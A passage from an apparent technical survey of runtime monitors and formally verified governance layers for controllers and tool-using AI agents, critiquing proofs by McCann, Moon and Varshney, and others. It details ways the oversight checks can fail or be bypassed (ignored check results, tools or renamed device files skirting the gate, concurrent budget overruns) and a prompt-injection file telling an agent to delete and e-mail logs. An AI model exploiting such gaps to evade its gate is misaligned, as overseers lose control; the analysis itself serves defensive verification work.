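An alarm can also be justified. Platzer's example models a ball that loses no energy when it bounces, so a real ball violates the monitor even when the monitor allows for measurement uncertainty.

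One way to loosen the check is to leave out the clock. The monitor then accepts any distance between p − Tv⁺ and p, here between 1 and 3 metres, which is all the safety proof needs. This doesn't solve the noise problem, because after a full cycle the correct value is 1 metre, the lower limit of the accepted range.

The engineer cannot simply add a tolerance to the monitor either. If the robot drives at its maximum allowed speed and the sensor then reads 0, an error of 1 centimetre could mean that the robot is already 1 centimetre too far. The sensor error has to be part of the model and the proof. Let every reading p̂ lie within Δ of the true distance. The monitor then checks whether some true starting distance and some true final distance, each within Δ of its reading, fit the equation of motion. For the robot this gives

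|p̂⁺ − (p̂ − t⁺v⁺)| ≤ 2Δ.

With Δ = 0.01 metres, the monitor accepts readings between 0.98 and 1.02. The safety theorem also requires more of the controller, whose choices must preserve the invariant for every true value consistent with the readings.

That requirement matters because small errors can accumulate without an alarm. Mitsch and Platzer prove that after n accepted steps, the true value can differ from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1). In the earlier example, a steady motor error moved the stationary robot forward by 10^−7 metres per cycle. The monitor's tolerance is 0.02 metres, 200,000 times larger, so the robot can reach the wall without triggering an alarm. The one-way robot cannot meet the stronger requirement because it cannot back away when its readings show that the wall is too close.

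A monitor with a memory detects drift much earlier. Mitsch and Platzer's version keeps a running range for the true value and narrows it with each reading. Suppose Δ = 0.1 and an aircraft measures the speed of another, which flies at constant speed, as 0.42, 0.55 and 0.68. Neighbouring readings differ by 0.13, less than 2Δ, so the simple monitor accepts them all. But the first two readings together place the speed between 0.45 and 0.52, while the third requires at least 0.58. No constant speed fits all three, so the monitor with a memory raises an alarm. For the stationary robot, the same method would raise an alarm by the time the total drift exceeded 4Δ, or 4 centimetres.

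The monitor handles motor errors similarly. If the actual speed can differ from the chosen one by up to δ, the monitor checks whether some error within that limit explains the motion, which widens the robot's tolerance to 2Δ + t⁺δ.

Mitsch and Platzer tested their monitors in simulations with random disturbances. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. In a water tank simulation with a noisy sensor, 94 percent of the steps that the monitor accepted fit the model, and the monitor accepted 93 percent of the steps that fit.

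### Alarms that come too late

A model monitor detects a departure from the model only after it has happened. Suppose the robot is 3 metres from the wall and chooses a speed of 6 metres per second but actually moves at 6.5. It hits the wall after 0.46 seconds, 0.04 seconds before the monitor raises an alarm at the end of the cycle. If it had chosen 4 metres per second and moved at 4.5, the alarm would have come with 75 centimetres left, in time to stop.

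Mitsch and Platzer's theorem about recovery from a model violation reflects this limit. It guarantees safety if the fallback takes over at the start of the violation and the system follows the model from then on. A real layer cannot go back to the start of the violation, and its fallback may depend on the part of the model that has just failed. For example, a robot cannot rely on stopping as its fallback if its motor still creeps when the command is 0.

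Simulation can reveal some departures from the model before deployment. Strauss and Mitsch compile their proved car-following rules to Python and run ModelPlex monitors in a driving simulator to measure how well the simulated cars agree with the model. An alarm in the simulator puts no one at risk, but the simulator is also only a model of real traffic.

### Safety for every disturbance within a bound

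A proof can instead cover departures in advance, as the repaired robot rule did for speed errors. Now let the robot have a sensor error of up to Δ, a speed error of up to δ, and cycles that can overrun by up to τ. It may choose any speed between −Vmax and Vmax that satisfies

p̂ − Δ − (T + τ)(v + δ) ≥ 0.

The true distance is at least p̂ − Δ. A cycle lasts at most T + τ, so the proof of the repaired rule applies with these two values in place of p and T. The robot may have to reverse when it is very close, so Vmax must be at least δ + 2Δ/(T + τ).

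These margins lower the speed limit only slightly in this example. With Δ = 0.02 metres, δ = 0.1 metres per second and τ = 0.01 seconds, the limit at a reading of 3 metres falls from 6 to 5.74 metres per second.

This proof needs a model that is accurate only to within the stated bounds, which weakens the objection from critics of provable safety that no model of the world is accurate enough. But those bounds are hard to establish. A wet floor could make the wheels slip by more than δ, and if an engineer chooses bounds wide enough for every conceivable floor, the robot may hardly be able to move. A monitor helps by detecting when the measurements no longer fit the bounds, but still only after the bounds have been exceeded.

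A disturbance bound also doesn't cover a new obstacle, because the obstacle adds unsafe states that the specification doesn't list. If someone leaves a box in the corridor, the robot can hit it while p ≥ 0 remains true. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repairs the barrier function only in the region around the obstacle, adjusts the controller there if necessary, and verifies that the old and new parts fit together. The method succeeded for all five new obstacles across four test systems, in tens of seconds on average, while retraining from scratch failed in most cases. It relies on other software to detect the obstacle, and the system has no valid proof until the repair is complete.

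### Choosing between models with data

Measurements can also help choose the model. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with several candidate models, each with its own safety proof and monitors. The controller discards candidates that the measurements contradict and takes only actions that are safe under all the rest.

Suppose the robot's wheels turn either at the commanded speed or 10 percent faster. From 3 metres away, with T = 0.5, the first model allows 6 metres per second and the second only 5.45, so the robot must stay below the lower limit. If it drives at 4 metres per second for half a second, the first model predicts a remaining distance of 1 metre and the second 0.8. An exact reading of 1 metre rules out the second model, and the robot may use the higher limit from then on. One version of the algorithm prioritizes actions that distinguish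 between models in this way.

The guarantee requires that one of the candidate models is correct and that some action is always safe under all the remaining candidates. If the wheels actually turn 20 percent faster, the robot could hit the wall before the monitors have ruled out both models.

### A certificate for tool-using agents

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (October 2026), Baheri and Wei estimate a model from an agent's logs, because no equation of motion describes a file system or a customer database. Their layer is a permission gate with a certified upper limit on the probability that the agent causes irreversible harm during a task.

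An engineer first chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has write permission and whether a user has confirmed the change. The answers together form the state s. An action a is a type of tool call, and the gate lists the allowed actions for each state. One action, HALT, hands control to a human and is always allowed. The certificate rests on five assumptions:

- The next state depends only on the current state and action, and on nothing that happened earlier.
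- Harm is permanent, so an unsafe state stays unsafe.
- HALT ends the task safely from any state that is not already unsafe.
- Tools respond in the same way whichever AI model makes the call.
- The engineer knows every state to which each call could lead, though not the probabilities.

For each pair of state and action, the method estimates the probabilities from the first n outcomes in the logs. The engineer has to fix n before looking at the logs, because the agent's earlier results influenced which calls it made later. For a pair with fewer than n outcomes, the method makes no estimate and assumes the worst outcome on the engineer's list.

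For the other pairs, the method allows for sampling error. Let k be the number of possible next states, R the number of pairs with more than one possible outcome, and κ the accepted probability that the logs are misleading. The estimated and true probabilities then differ by at most

β = √((2/n) ln((2^k − 2)R/κ)),

where the difference is the sum of the absolute differences over all outcomes. With probability at least 1 − κ, this holds for every pair at once. In the worst case, a probability of β/2 moves from the safest outcomes to the most dangerous ones.

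The certificate combines the worst permitted action with the worst probabilities. Let V_j(s) be the highest possible risk with j calls left. It is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after HALT. In every other state V_0 is 0, and for j ≥ 1

V_j(s) = max_a max_q Σ q(s′)V_{j−1}(s′),

where a ranges over the allowed actions, q over the probabilities within β of the estimate, and the sum over the possible next states s′. With confidence of at least 1 − κ, any agent behind the gate has a probability of at most V_N(s₀) of causing harm within N calls, where s₀ is the initial state. The limit does not depend on which AI model runs the agent, so a developer can replace the model without repeating the analysis.

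The allowance for sampling error can be large. Suppose the only permitted action besides HALT either changes nothing or causes harm, and it caused harm in 0.5 percent of 4,000 logged calls. With R = 20 and κ = 0.05, β is about 0.058, so the true rate could be as high as 3.4 percent per call. Over ten calls, the certified risk is 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10, or about 29 percent, while the logged rate would give 5 percent. With 400,000 logged calls, the certified risk falls to just under 8 percent.

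Baheri and Wei tested the method on a small grid where they could calculate the exact risk. One certificate gave a limit of 7.2 percent, while the true worst-case risk was 0.9 percent. They repeated the test 100 times at each of two log sizes, using fresh logs each time, and the true risk never exceeded the certified limit.

They also simulated a file system, with logs from a careful agent that never took a dangerous action. A gate that treated the logged frequencies as exact certified a risk of zero, but an adversarial agent always caused harm. Their own gate blocked 4.2 percent of state-action pairs, and the adversary never succeeded.

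Seven controllers then used the same gate for 150 tasks each: a scripted agent and three small open language models, each at two settings. Without the gate, 0 to 84.7 percent of tasks ended in harm, depending on the controller. With it, none of the 1,050 tasks did. In one set of tests on the largest model, a file contained hidden instructions to delete production logs and e-mail them out. The attack succeeded in 31 of 39 tasks without the gate and in none with it.

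The first assumption is the hardest to justify. If a file server locks an account after three failed writes, the next result depends on the number of earlier failures, which the state may not record. Baheri and Wei calculate the cost of a limited violation. Suppose that for the same state and action, two different histories can change the next-state probabilities by at most η, again as a sum of absolute differences. Each call can then move an extra η/2 of probability towards harm, so over N calls the certified risk rises by at most

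Nη/2.

For ten calls and η = 0.02, this is 10 percentage points, twice the 5 percent total risk allowed in the file-system experiment.

The logs cannot establish that η is small. Baheri and Wei test whether the next state depends on the previous state as well as the current one. When they removed the fact that records user confirmation, they found this dependence in 4 of 7 testable pairs. When they restored the fact, they found none, but the test cannot detect dependence on older events or in situations missing from the logs. They conclude that the test can refute a choice of facts but cannot certify one.

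The measured differences are also too noisy to use as a bound. The largest difference in the logs was 0.14, even though the next state on the grid depended only on the current state and action. Over 16 calls, the formula could add as much as 1.12 to the risk, which is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

If the engineer lists too many possible next states, the certificate becomes looser but stays valid. The guarantee no longer applies, however, if a software update introduces a next state that is missing from the list.

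### Controllers tested under a second model of motion

*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a proved controller's performance can depend on the system model. Language models and classical search programs proposed spacecraft controllers, each with a certificate similar to a barrier function, and a checker verified the certificates in exact arithmetic. Jain and colleagues generated Lean proofs for the best designs, including 12 for docking and 12 for pursuing a target that tries to escape. The language models took part only in the design, so the finished controllers are ordinary formulas.

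The proofs use exact real numbers and describe the spacecraft only at instants one second apart. They calculate each new position with an Euler step, which treats velocity as constant during the second and so leaves out the effect of thrust on position. At the fleeing target's maximum acceleration of 0.01 metres per second squared, this omits 5 millimetres of movement each second. The best pursuit design had a certified capture radius of only 0.0286, which combines the distance in metres and the relative speed in metres per second.

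Jain and colleagues rechecked all 24 designs with a more accurate model, in which each thruster holds its command for the full second. Every design still had a valid certificate. The certified docking times were 0.78 to 1.08 times their earlier values, but the pursuit results changed much more.

| Pursuit designs | Growth in certified radius | Growth in simulated distance | Simulated distance under the second model |
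|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the smallest original radii | 2.9 to 4.7 times | 1.5 to 2.4 times | 0.029 to 0.043 |
| Other six | 1.04 to 1.55 times | 0.83 to 1.6 times | below 0.024 |

The designs that led under the Euler model lost their lead under the more accurate one. The leading group included designs from three language models and a classical optimiser, so the problem was not specific to AI-generated designs. Searching for the smallest certified radius may favour controllers that benefit from the Euler model's simplifications. Jain and colleagues attribute part of the growth to certificates shaped for that model. They planned the certificate checks in advance but not the simulations. The comparison covers only these 12 pursuit designs.

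Neither model covers what happens between the one-second instants or how far the simplified orbital equations differ from real orbits. The pursuit proofs also put no limit on the pursuer's thrust.

Rounding had a much smaller effect than the change in the model of motion, which made one certified capture radius 4.7 times as large. Jain and colleagues added measurement noise and rounding errors to the Euler model, and all 24 designs again kept a certificate. The Lean proofs assume the bound on rounding error, so they do not show that any particular flight program meets it. For a program that does, 32-bit arithmetic reduces the measurement error a design can tolerate by at most 0.4 percent.

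## Case reports of proved governance layers for software agents

Rounding mattered little for the spacecraft controllers and matters even less for most software agents, because a permission gate mainly compares names and counts. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) gives typical rules: a role may call two named tools and nothing else, it may make at most three calls per minute, and three identical calls within five minutes count as a loop. A processor compares names and small whole numbers exactly, so rounding errors can't invalidate a proof about such rules.

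A request counter can also reach its limit without danger, so it does not need the margin that the corridor robot needed. If an agent may make 10,000 requests and has made 9,999, the gate allows one more, because 9,999 + 1 ≤ 10,000, and rejects the one after that.

Rounding matters again when a rule compares a classifier's score with a threshold, and whole numbers can overflow, as in Cedar. The assumption of an exact system model remains a problem for every gate. For example, the limit of three calls per minute depends on a clock, and the count is correct only if every call passes through the gate.

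### McCann's safety predicate

*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) reports 454 theorems about Mashin, a platform for AI workflows. The proofs take up about 12,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq, with no step left unproved. The number of theorems is a poor measure of the result's strength, since McCann describes only 30 as core results, and 56 confirm that a definition covers every case. The paper's breakdown of theorems by type adds up to 548, not 454.

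In McCann's model, a program cannot act on the outside world directly. It can only issue directives, which are requests of 14 kinds, such as a language-model call, a file operation or a web request. A wrapper handles each directive as follows:

1. It runs four checks, including one on trust and one on permission.
2. If any check answers "no", it loops forever and does nothing else.
3. Otherwise it carries out the action, which may involve several effects on the outside world.
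4. It runs three more stages, which include guardrails and record-keeping, and returns the result.

The main theorem states that every program run through this wrapper satisfies a predicate called gov_safe, however long the program runs. The guarantee therefore depends on what gov_safe requires.

The predicate follows a program's behaviour step by step and keeps a flag, which is false at the start. The printed Rocq code and its explanation give four rules:

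- Returning a result is always safe.
- A silent step of calculation is safe if the rest of the program is safe with the flag unchanged.
- A check is safe if the rest of the program, for either answer, is safe with the flag set to true.
- An effect is safe only if the flag is true and the rest of the program is safe with the flag still true.

The flag turns true even if the check returns "no", and no rule sets it back to false. A program that runs the check once, ignores the result, and then deletes files forever therefore satisfies gov_safe, because the flag stays true and every deletion satisfies the last rule.

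Once the flag is true, none of the four rules can fail, whatever the program does. The predicate therefore excludes only an effect that comes before the first check, so the main theorem proves only that a wrapped program performs a check before its first effect.

The text of *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (McCann, 2026) supports this reading. McCann notes that a check sets the flag to true regardless of its current value, and describes checks as granting permission at any level. To show that the predicate does not accept everything, McCann proves that an effect is unsafe while the flag is false. The lemma is correct, but the flag is never false again after the first check.

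The wrapper is much stricter than the predicate. It checks every directive and performs no effect if the directive is denied. A program cannot avoid the wrapper, because the model's type system does not let it express a direct effect. In the model, Mashin's wrapper therefore cannot produce the file-deleting program, even though the predicate would accept it. A separate theorem about the model of Mashin's interpreter states that a denied directive causes no effect, which is closer to what a user would want to know.

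The definition of gov_safe printed in *Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution* (McCann, 2026) is stricter. Under it, the flag becomes false after a "no" and after every effect. This excludes the file-deleting program, but it also excludes an approved action with two effects, such as reading a file and then sending it, because no check comes between them. The wrapper allows such actions, and the main theorem covers every possible way of carrying out an action, so the theorem cannot hold for the stricter definition.

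| Behaviour | Looser definition | Stricter definition | Possible under the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| An effect with no check before it | Rejects | Rejects | No |
| Four checks answer "yes", then one effect | Accepts | Accepts | Yes |
| Four checks answer "yes", then two effects of the same action | Accepts | Rejects | Yes |
| A check answers "no", then an effect | Accepts | Rejects | No |
| One approved action, then another with no checks | Accepts | Rejects | No |

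The difference matters to anyone who reuses the proofs for another system. McCann defines a general class of governance wrappers by three axioms. Every wrapped program must satisfy gov_safe, the wrapper must not change the outcome when all checks pass, and equivalent ways of carrying out an action must remain equivalent after wrapping. The other theorems then hold for any wrapper that meets these axioms. Under the looser definition, a wrapper that runs the checks but ignores the results appears to meet all three axioms, although it would never block anything.

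A predicate that matched the wrapper would set the flag to true only after all four checks for an action had returned "yes", and reset it to false when the action ended. The printed wrapper seems to satisfy this condition, so Mashin would need a new theorem but could keep its design.

### Random tests of the running system

Mashin's runtime is written in Elixir and runs on BEAM, the Erlang virtual machine. To connect the proofs to the runtime, McCann wrote a Rocq model of its decisions about trust levels and capabilities (permissions for particular kinds of action). A 148-line reference interpreter implements this model in Elixir. Tests then compared the interpreter's decisions with the runtime's on randomly generated directives, trust levels and sets of capabilities.

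The 188th random input revealed a real fault. A program with the capability to execute commands tried to run one, and the specification allowed it, but the runtime refused. One part of the runtime called the capability "compute.exec", while another recognised only "compute.code.execute". Each part worked correctly on its own, so unit tests missed the mismatch. The fault was unrelated to rounding, and it was a safe failure because it blocked a permitted action. In a system with "forbid" rules, a similar mismatch could stop a rule from ever applying.

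After McCann fixed the fault, more than 70,000 random tests found no disagreement between the specification and the runtime. They covered seven properties with 10,000 inputs each, but only one of the seven concerns the general decision to allow or deny. Others check, for example, that higher trust never removes a permission. If the specification and the runtime disagreed on 0.03 percent of inputs, 10,000 independent tests would still have a 5 percent chance of missing it. That figure assumes random inputs, but an attacker would choose them deliberately.

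The paper gives two accounts of what the tests compared. In describing the method, McCann says that they checked the runtime against the reference interpreter, which fits the fault they found. In the list of limitations, McCann says that they checked the Rocq model against the reference interpreter, "not the BEAM runtime directly". McCann reports that Rocq code, automatically translated to OCaml, now makes the governance decisions inside the runtime. This is a stronger link than random testing, but it still relies on the translation, the connection between OCaml and BEAM, and the virtual machine. McCann compares the evidence with that for seL4, but seL4 has a proof that connects its specification to its C code.

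### The assumption that every effect passes through the gate

McCann's trusted base includes the assumption that programs have no hidden effects. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) state a similar assumption, which they call effect exclusivity, as a condition of their result. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to verify a model of PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. The model represents the AI as a procedure with no body, which may return any action of the right type, so a proof about it covers every action an AI could choose, however capable the AI is.

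Under the policy, the agent may read files only inside its workspace, call only listed tools, and take only a limited number of steps. According to the theorem, every event the layer emits obeys the policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI proposes.

Moon and Varshney prove that an abstract state machine is safe and relate it to a detailed one that follows the framework's operation more closely. They show that the two start in matching states, that every step of the detailed machine matches a step of the abstract one, and that whenever the abstract step obeys the policy, the detailed step does too. By induction, the detailed machine never breaks the policy.

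This result applies to a deployed agent only if every external effect corresponds to an event in the model. The theorem does not cover direct Python calls, other routes to the network or file system, or faults in the operating system. A broad interface also weakens the guarantee. If one of the permitted actions is "run this shell command", the proof can show that the agent uses that action correctly, but not what the command does.

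The trusted base also includes the policy, the rules that match the two machines, Dafny and its compiler, and the code that converts the AI's text into a typed action. Dafny generates the Python program, but Moon and Varshney state that the theorem is about the state machine, not the running Python. For example, suppose the state machine treats a path as plain text and the workspace contains a link to a file outside it. The link's path satisfies the rule, but reading it would reveal the outside file.

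A proved rule can also restrict nothing. Moon and Varshney used language models to write the specifications and proofs. In one test, the agent retrieved documents, but the policy template had no fields for its data. A language model given the agent's code left a template field empty. The rule about that field required every entry to be permitted, so it held vacuously because there were no entries. The specification passed three automatic quality checks, and Dafny accepted the proof. When the language model was not given the code, it used the template field to represent the agent's own data, so the rule did restrict something. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that every safety rule applies to something the system can do.

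David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, prove a similar theorem in Lean for agents that test websites for security flaws. A contract permits an effect only if its target is in scope, its type is allowed, no rule forbids it, the budgets can cover it, and any data it declares goes to an authorised recipient. For each resource r, the budget condition is

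cost_r(e) + Σ cost_r(e_j) ≤ B(r),

where e is the proposed effect, the sum runs over the effects e_j that have already happened, and B(r) is the budget. All of these quantities are natural numbers, so the condition involves no rounding, unlike the one in Sargsyan's error budget.

The theorem is that, for any finite list of proposed effects, the effects the gate admits satisfy the contract. The proof is by induction. An empty list satisfies the contract. If the effects admitted so far satisfy it, the gate either rejects the next effect, which changes nothing, or admits it after checking exactly the conditions the contract requires.

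This proof is short because the gate's test and the definition of safety are the same. The harder task is to ensure that the list matches what the agent really does. David and colleagues name three obligations for the developer, none of which Lean checks:

- Every real effect must correspond to a correct event in the model.
- Every event must reach the gate before the effect happens, and the effect must not happen if the gate rejects it.
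- The event must list every disclosure of data that the contract is meant to control.

Their main example allows only the web request methods GET and HEAD, which normally retrieve information without changing anything. A gate in the operating system's kernel could not enforce this rule on encrypted connections because it could not read the method, so the gate has to inspect each request before encryption. Even then, the model records the destination, port, protocol, method and size of a request, but not the address of the page. If a badly designed website deletes a record whenever someone opens a certain link, the contract allows the deletion as an ordinary GET request.

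The theorem also assumes that the gate handles effects one at a time. If a real gate handled two requests at once, it could read 9,999 on the counter for each and approve both, bringing the total to 10,001. The agent would exceed its budget even though every calculation was exact.

David and colleagues state that the theorem no longer applies if an agent acquires a tool that bypasses the gate. No algorithm can determine in advance, for every possible tool, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden effect. They therefore recommend running new tools in a sandbox whose only route to the outside passes through the gate.

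McCann's companion paper *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (2026) proposes a sandbox of this kind. It compiles parts of a workflow to WebAssembly, a format in which code can reach the outside only through functions the host program supplies. A certifier then signs the code to confirm that it has no other effects. The proof still assumes that the host's functions can be trusted, and anyone who stole the signing key could certify any program. The method also does not yet cover components written in Elixir, because no suitable compiler exists.

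### Running the proved code

David and colleagues describe a formal model and leave the implementation to others. In two other projects, the proofs are about the same Lean code that runs, so a programmer cannot introduce errors by rewriting the rules in another language. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), the rules are ordinary Lean definitions, which the gate executes in compiled form. A rule can require, for example, that an agent read a resource before writing to it, or that a change happen at most once even if the agent retries after an unclear response. The gate takes its evidence from records of earlier events and the state of the system, not from text in a tool's output.

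*Agenra* (2026) also puts a Lean program between the agent and its tools. The program deducts from the agent's quota and uses up any approval before the tool runs. If the program handles calls one at a time, this order prevents two calls from using the same approval.

A system that executes the proved functions can still give them incorrect inputs. Agenra depends on correct Python code to pass calls to Lean, an accurate description of each data source from the developer, and correct behaviour from external tools. It can confirm that a reviewer approved an action and that the agent has not already used the approval, but it cannot confirm that the reviewer was right. Both systems also depend on Lean's compiler and runtime, which can have faults.

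### Deployment failures as error terms

A theorem can include the probability that an assumption about deployment fails. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) does this for a system that records and checks an agent's actions. A gateway approves or denies each action, an effector carries out the approved ones, and a recorder adds signed events to a log that is hard to alter. A validator then checks the log and issues a certificate only if the log passes.

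The certificate is supposed to guarantee that the agent had permission for every action and stayed within the permitted scope, that denied actions had no effect, and that nobody changed the log. It should also be possible to replay the recorded execution and get the same result. Rhodes and Kang prove on paper that an attacker can get a valid certificate for an execution that violates one of these guarantees with a probability of at most

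q_g s_g + q_r s_r + q_h² c + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock.

The first three terms cover attacks on the cryptography. Here s_g and s_r are the probabilities of forging a signature from the gateway or the recorder, and c is the probability of finding two inputs with the same hash. The factors q_g, q_r and q_h count the opportunities for each attack. The remaining terms cover failures of the deployment:

- ε_tc is the probability that an effect happens without a record.
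- ε_dep is the probability that an action depends on an input that nobody declared or saved.
- ε_clock is the probability that the recorder's clock runs backwards.

The deployment terms can easily dominate the bound. If the cryptographic terms add up to 10^−24 and ε_tc is 0.001, the bound is about 0.1 percent, and stronger signatures would make no practical difference. Rhodes and Kang give no values for the deployment terms, which they say depend on operational controls, such as how an organisation manages its credentials.

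They also show how an engineer can reduce ε_tc. If only the effector has the credentials to make lasting changes, and it must receive a signed confirmation from the recorder before each one, then every lasting change has a record. The argument fails if someone steals the effector's credentials or another component has a copy, so ε_tc must include that risk. The general assumption that all effects are mediated becomes a specific question about who holds which credentials.

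Other assumptions have no term in the formula. For example, the theorem assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway's or the recorder's signing keys. An operator who thinks there is a 1 percent chance of such a compromise must add one percentage point to the bound on total risk.

Like the δ in the corridor robot's repaired rule, the error terms make a hidden assumption explicit. But the robot's rule uses δ to choose a safer speed, while the error terms only show how much risk remains. A small total also doesn't mean that the permitted actions are harmless, because, as Rhodes and Kang note, an agent can receive a valid certificate for a harmful action that its contract allows.

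### A hash function that never collides

Cryptographic proofs make an assumption closely similar to exact arithmetic. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a governance layer, called a rule enforcement module, for machines such as cars. The controller loads the module and its rules only if they carry a valid digital signature, which is meant to stop the AI from replacing them.

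The signature does not apply to the file directly. A hash function first reduces the file to a short value of fixed length, and the developer signs that value. Wang and colleagues prove by hand that every command reaching the machine is acceptable, whatever the AI does. One of their assumptions is that for all x and y,

hash(x) = hash(y) ↔ x = y.

In other words, two different files never have the same hash. No fixed-length hash function can satisfy this assumption for files of unlimited length. The prototype uses SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible outputs, but there are 2^257 different files of exactly 257 bits, so at least two of them must share a hash (a collision). Read literally, the theorem is therefore vacuous for the prototype.

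The assumption is consistent on its own, because an imaginary hash with outputs of unlimited length could satisfy it. A proof assistant will therefore accept it as an axiom about an abstract hash function. McCann uses the same axiom in the Rocq proofs about Mashin's tamper-evident log.

The usual defence is that nobody will ever encounter a collision. Wang and colleagues say this in words, but their formula omits the exception for collisions. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, the probability of a collision among n different files is at most about n²/2^257. For 2^64 files, or about 18 billion billion, the bound is 2^−129, or about 1.5 × 10^−39. A deliberate search for any two colliding files would take around 2^128 attempts.

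This defence requires a limit on the attacker's computing power, since an unlimited attacker could search until it found a collision. Wang and colleagues give their AI "infinite intelligence", but argue that it could not search through all possible cryptographic keys. Their attacker therefore knows everything about the system but has limited computing power. Even with that limit, it might find a faster method than trying every possibility. Researchers found one for SHA-1, an older hash function, and published two colliding files in 2017.

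Most of the theorem still holds under a weaker assumption that allows the AI to find a usable hash collision with probability ε during the system's lifetime. The proof uses the hash assumption to show that the loaded module and rules are the ones the developers signed, and both conclusions now hold except with probability at most ε. The theorem then states that every command is acceptable, except with a probability of at most ε plus the probability of a forged signature. It no longer holds with certainty or against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The bound in Proof of Execution already has this form.

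Assuming that a hash has no collisions is a much milder simplification than assuming that arithmetic is exact. Rounding errors occur constantly in normal operation, while a SHA-256 collision is extremely unlikely unless someone finds a weakness in the function.

Wang and colleagues also assume that people can write rules that make every command acceptable once the module enforces them, which is much harder to justify. The rest of the proof shows that the AI cannot tamper with those rules, but not that the rules are good enough. The printed proof also appears to contain a slip. The formula for loading the rules compares the signed rules with themselves instead of with the loaded rules, so the next step does not follow. The intended formula is easy to guess, but a proof assistant would have rejected the step.

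The system also depends on every command passing through the enforcement module. In the prototype, a small program in the Linux kernel allows only this module to open the file that controls the car's actuators. The printed code recognises the file only by name. A malicious process with administrator rights might therefore be able to create another file for the same device under a different name and send commands through it, even if the hash function had no collisions.

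## Faults found in verified software and in finite-precision systems

Random tests of Mashin found that two parts of the runtime used different names for the same permission, a fault that lay outside McCann's proofs. Researchers have found similar faults in a verified compression library, a verified compiler and several verified distributed systems. In 2026 they also found faults in the proof assistant Lean.

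The cases below can show where faults occur, but they can't be used to estimate how often governance layers fail. People chose systems that interested them and published what they found, so the cases are not a random sample. None of the systems is a governance layer for an AI system, and nobody counted how many correct decisions they made for each wrong one.

### A compression library written by AI agents

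By April 2026, ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved much of it correct in Lean. According to one of the main theorems, for any data smaller than 2^30 bytes (one gigabyte) and any compression level,

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

Two functions that returned the data unchanged would also satisfy this. Other proofs in the library cover the compressed format and its checksum.

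*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt to break the library with Claude's help. The tester first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up early on learning that the code had proofs. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. They ran the code 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours. Claude also wrote 48 test files modelled on known attacks against zlib.

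The test found a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on, and a crash in the part of the library that reads ZIP archives. It found no memory fault in the library's own code.

The runtime fault was an error of finite arithmetic. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory, using the extra 24 for its own records. This is correct for unbounded whole numbers, but a 64-bit processor discards any multiple of 2^64. For the largest 64-bit number, n = 2^64 − 1, the sum is

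24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23,

which the processor stores as 23. The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then allowed the program to read up to 2^64 − 1 bytes into them. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes could trigger the fault by claiming to contain an entry of that size. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had the fault.

The crash came from the same field in the file. The archive reader requested as much memory as the field specified, without checking that size against the file's actual length. A value of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) exhausted the memory and stopped the program. The agents had proved nothing about the archive reader. The missing check, which the ordinary unzip program performs, would also have kept the malicious file from reaching the fault in the runtime.

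Neither fault contradicts a theorem, but the test shows less about the value of the proofs than the number of runs suggests. The fuzzers checked for crashes and illegal memory access, not wrong output. Lean's design prevents most memory faults even in unproved code, and the unproved archive reader had none of its own.

The number of runs doesn't give a failure rate either. As with McCann's random tests, the result applies only to inputs like the ones tested, and an attacker would choose different inputs.

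### False proofs that Lean accepted

A fault in a proof assistant can undermine any theorem checked with it. Lean's kernel checks each finished proof. If a fault lets the kernel accept a proof of False, a statement that is never true, it will accept a proof of any statement, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Lean's developers fixed several of these soundness faults in the summer of 2026.

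Patrick Hulin found a fault in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1 (July 2026). The kernel failed to reject certain definitions that contained undefined variables. To exploit this, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted. The developers recommend checking proofs from possibly dishonest sources with a tool called comparator, which this fault did not affect.

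The next fault did affect comparator. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about whole numbers. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour or so, according to their *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) attribute the fault to the kernel skipping part of its type check for nested data types.

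Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more routes to a proof of False, which Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 (2026) describe:

- The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test can miss a true equality, so it might match a with b and b with c but not a with c. The kernel stored successful matches in groups, so it accepted a and c as equal if it had already made the other two comparisons. A crafted proof exploited the fact that the answer depended on the order of the questions.
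- Lean restricts how a proof can extract data from another proof. When the kernel could not tell whether an expression was a proposition, it treated it as ordinary data instead of rejecting it, and so skipped the restriction.
- Lean's runtime counts the references to each object with a 32-bit number. A crafted input could make this number overflow, which caused the runtime to release memory that the kernel was still using. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could turn this into a proof of False.

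Lean was also exposed to arithmetic errors through GMP, the library it uses to calculate with large whole numbers. According to the release notes for Lean 4.33.1 (2026), older versions of GMP could lead to false results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases had included one of these versions, so a proof about exact arithmetic could have depended on a machine's incorrect arithmetic.

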